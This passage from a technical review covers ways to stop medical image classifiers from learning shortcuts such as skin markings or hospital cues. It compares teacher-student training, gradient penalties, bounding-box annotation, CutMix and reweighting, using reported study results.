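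The noise was harder to suppress than the squares. With noise, the student's sensitivity still differed by 38 percentage points between images that followed the misleading link and those that went against it, compared with 8 points for the fixed square. After ordinary training, the gap was 100 points for both shortcuts.

Boland and colleagues also tested how large and how clean the teacher's training set must be. A teacher trained on only 56 skin images greatly reduced the student's reliance on the shortcut, though larger sets worked better. The student's results were noticeably worse when the noise or fixed square appeared on just 5% of the teacher's diseased images, but the random square did little harm even at 15%. Developers building a clean set should therefore check most carefully for the most obvious markings.

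### When only the location of the disease is known

If a doctor has outlined the disease, the training can penalise a network for responding to anything outside the outline. *GradMask* (2019) does this by adding

λ ‖ ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁|/∂x · (1 − m) ‖₂

to the loss. Here ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the outputs for healthy and diseased, x is the image, and m is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The penalty grows when small changes to outside pixels would change the difference between the two outputs. For the coloured patches in ISIC skin images, where the location of the marking is known instead, the developer can apply the penalty only to the patch.

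Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this and other penalties. One of them, ActDiff, penalises differences between the network's internal values for the original image and for a copy with the pixels outside the outline shuffled. The first test used pictures of one or two crosses, with a small box in the corner that indicated the correct answer in the training images and the wrong answer in the test images.

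Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0, as expected from a network that relied only on the box. A network trained with ActDiff learned to recognise the crosses. The gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Shuffling the outside pixels in every training image, a form of removal that needs no special loss, also worked.

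On real chest radiographs, the penalties also helped when the link between disease and hospital, or disease and camera angle, changed after training, but networks whose heatmaps matched the doctors' outlines more closely were not reliably better at diagnosis. The hospital affects the texture of the whole picture, including the lungs, so restricting a network to the outlined area does not remove this cue. Calipers would pose the same problem because they touch the edge of the lesion. Viviano and colleagues note that earlier studies of such penalties generally found small gains on real images and much larger ones on artificial images.

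Another option is to discard the background during training. *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) uses a second model to predict which parts of an image people would look at. A vision transformer then keeps only the 49, 64 or 81 highest-scoring of its 196 patches. This would usually remove a letter in the corner, but it would also remove a lesion that the second model scored too low.

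Doctors can also draw a box around each lesion and have a network learn to find the boxes. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, compared this with yes-or-no labels, using 34,501 chest radiographs and nine findings. When given at least 40% of the training images, the two networks did about equally well on new images from the same source. The table shows their AUCs on images from other sources.

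| Finding and test images | Yes-or-no labels, all training images | Boxes, 20% of training images | Boxes, all training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, NIH | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Fracture, Spain | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Nodule, Spain | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Pneumonia, Spain | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Enlarged heart, Spain | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Boxes helped most with small findings that can appear in many places. For fractures and nodules, training on 5,763 images with boxes gave better results than training on 28,673 without. Adding 179,919 CheXpert images with yes-or-no labels did not give the same benefit. It lowered the AUC for four of the nine findings in the internal test, and for nodules in the Spanish images it lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.55.

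The boxes may not fully explain the difference between the two networks. The networks had different designs, and the one trained with boxes saw images of 768 by 768 pixels instead of 512 by 512, which can itself help with detecting nodules. The boxes also took more work than yes-or-no labels, which software can extract from reports. Two radiologists labelled each image with the help of its report, and a senior colleague settled disagreements about the boxes. Both networks did worse on outside images, so Luo and colleagues believe that the one trained with boxes still used shortcuts, though less than the other.

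### When nothing is known about the marking

Some methods disrupt shortcuts without identifying them. CutMix replaces part of each training image with part of another and mixes the two labels to match, so a corner mark and the lungs in the same image may come from different patients. Just Train Twice trains a network once, finds the images it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them, on the assumption that a network that relies on a marking will fail on images where the marking misleads.

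Boland and colleagues tested both on their planted shortcuts. When every diseased training image had the random square, CutMix raised the AUC on the shortcut test from 0.554 to 0.758, about the same as the guided student. It did less well with the fixed square (0.680) and barely helped with noise (0.529), which is present in any part of the image that remains.

Just Train Twice needs training images that break the link between the marking and the label. When 75% of the training images followed the link with the fixed square, it reduced the sensitivity gap from 39 to 26 percentage points. At 95% it didn't help: the gap was 95 points, compared with 91 for ordinary training. Group DRO, which uses labels for the marking to focus training on the group with the highest loss, did no better at 95% (98 points). The guided student's gap was 9 points, but its teacher was the only model with clean images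 to learn from, and the researchers did not tune the other methods for these data.

### Real markings and simple removal

Experiments with artificially added marks make these methods look easier to use than they are. A researcher who adds a square to some images knows which ones have it and can produce a clean copy of each. With real markings, the images without them often come from different patients. Moles without ink, for example, may be the ones nobody found suspicious, so a teacher network trained on them would learn from few early melanomas.

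Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to a different cue. Weighting can even create a new link between a cue and the disease. Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, one hospital supplied all 80 unmarked diseased images and 320 of the unmarked healthy ones. Before weighting, that hospital accounts for 40% of the images in each class, so knowing the hospital does not help predict the disease. After weighting, it accounts for 72% of the diseased images and 36% of the healthy ones, and predicting the disease from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.68. Developers should therefore check the weighted data for links between the disease and the hospital, the scanner and the patient's sex.

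Removal is usually the better starting point for markings that software can find and erase cleanly. It needs no diagnosis-by-marking table, works even when every diseased image is marked, and did better than false marks in the thyroid study. Oversampling takes almost no extra work once the labels exist, and suits cues that cannot be erased. A developer could also combine removal with a teacher model by carefully retouching a few hundred images by hand, training the teacher on those, and using it to guide a student model on the rest. This would avoid choosing different patients for the clean set, but any trace left by the retouching could become a shortcut for the teacher.
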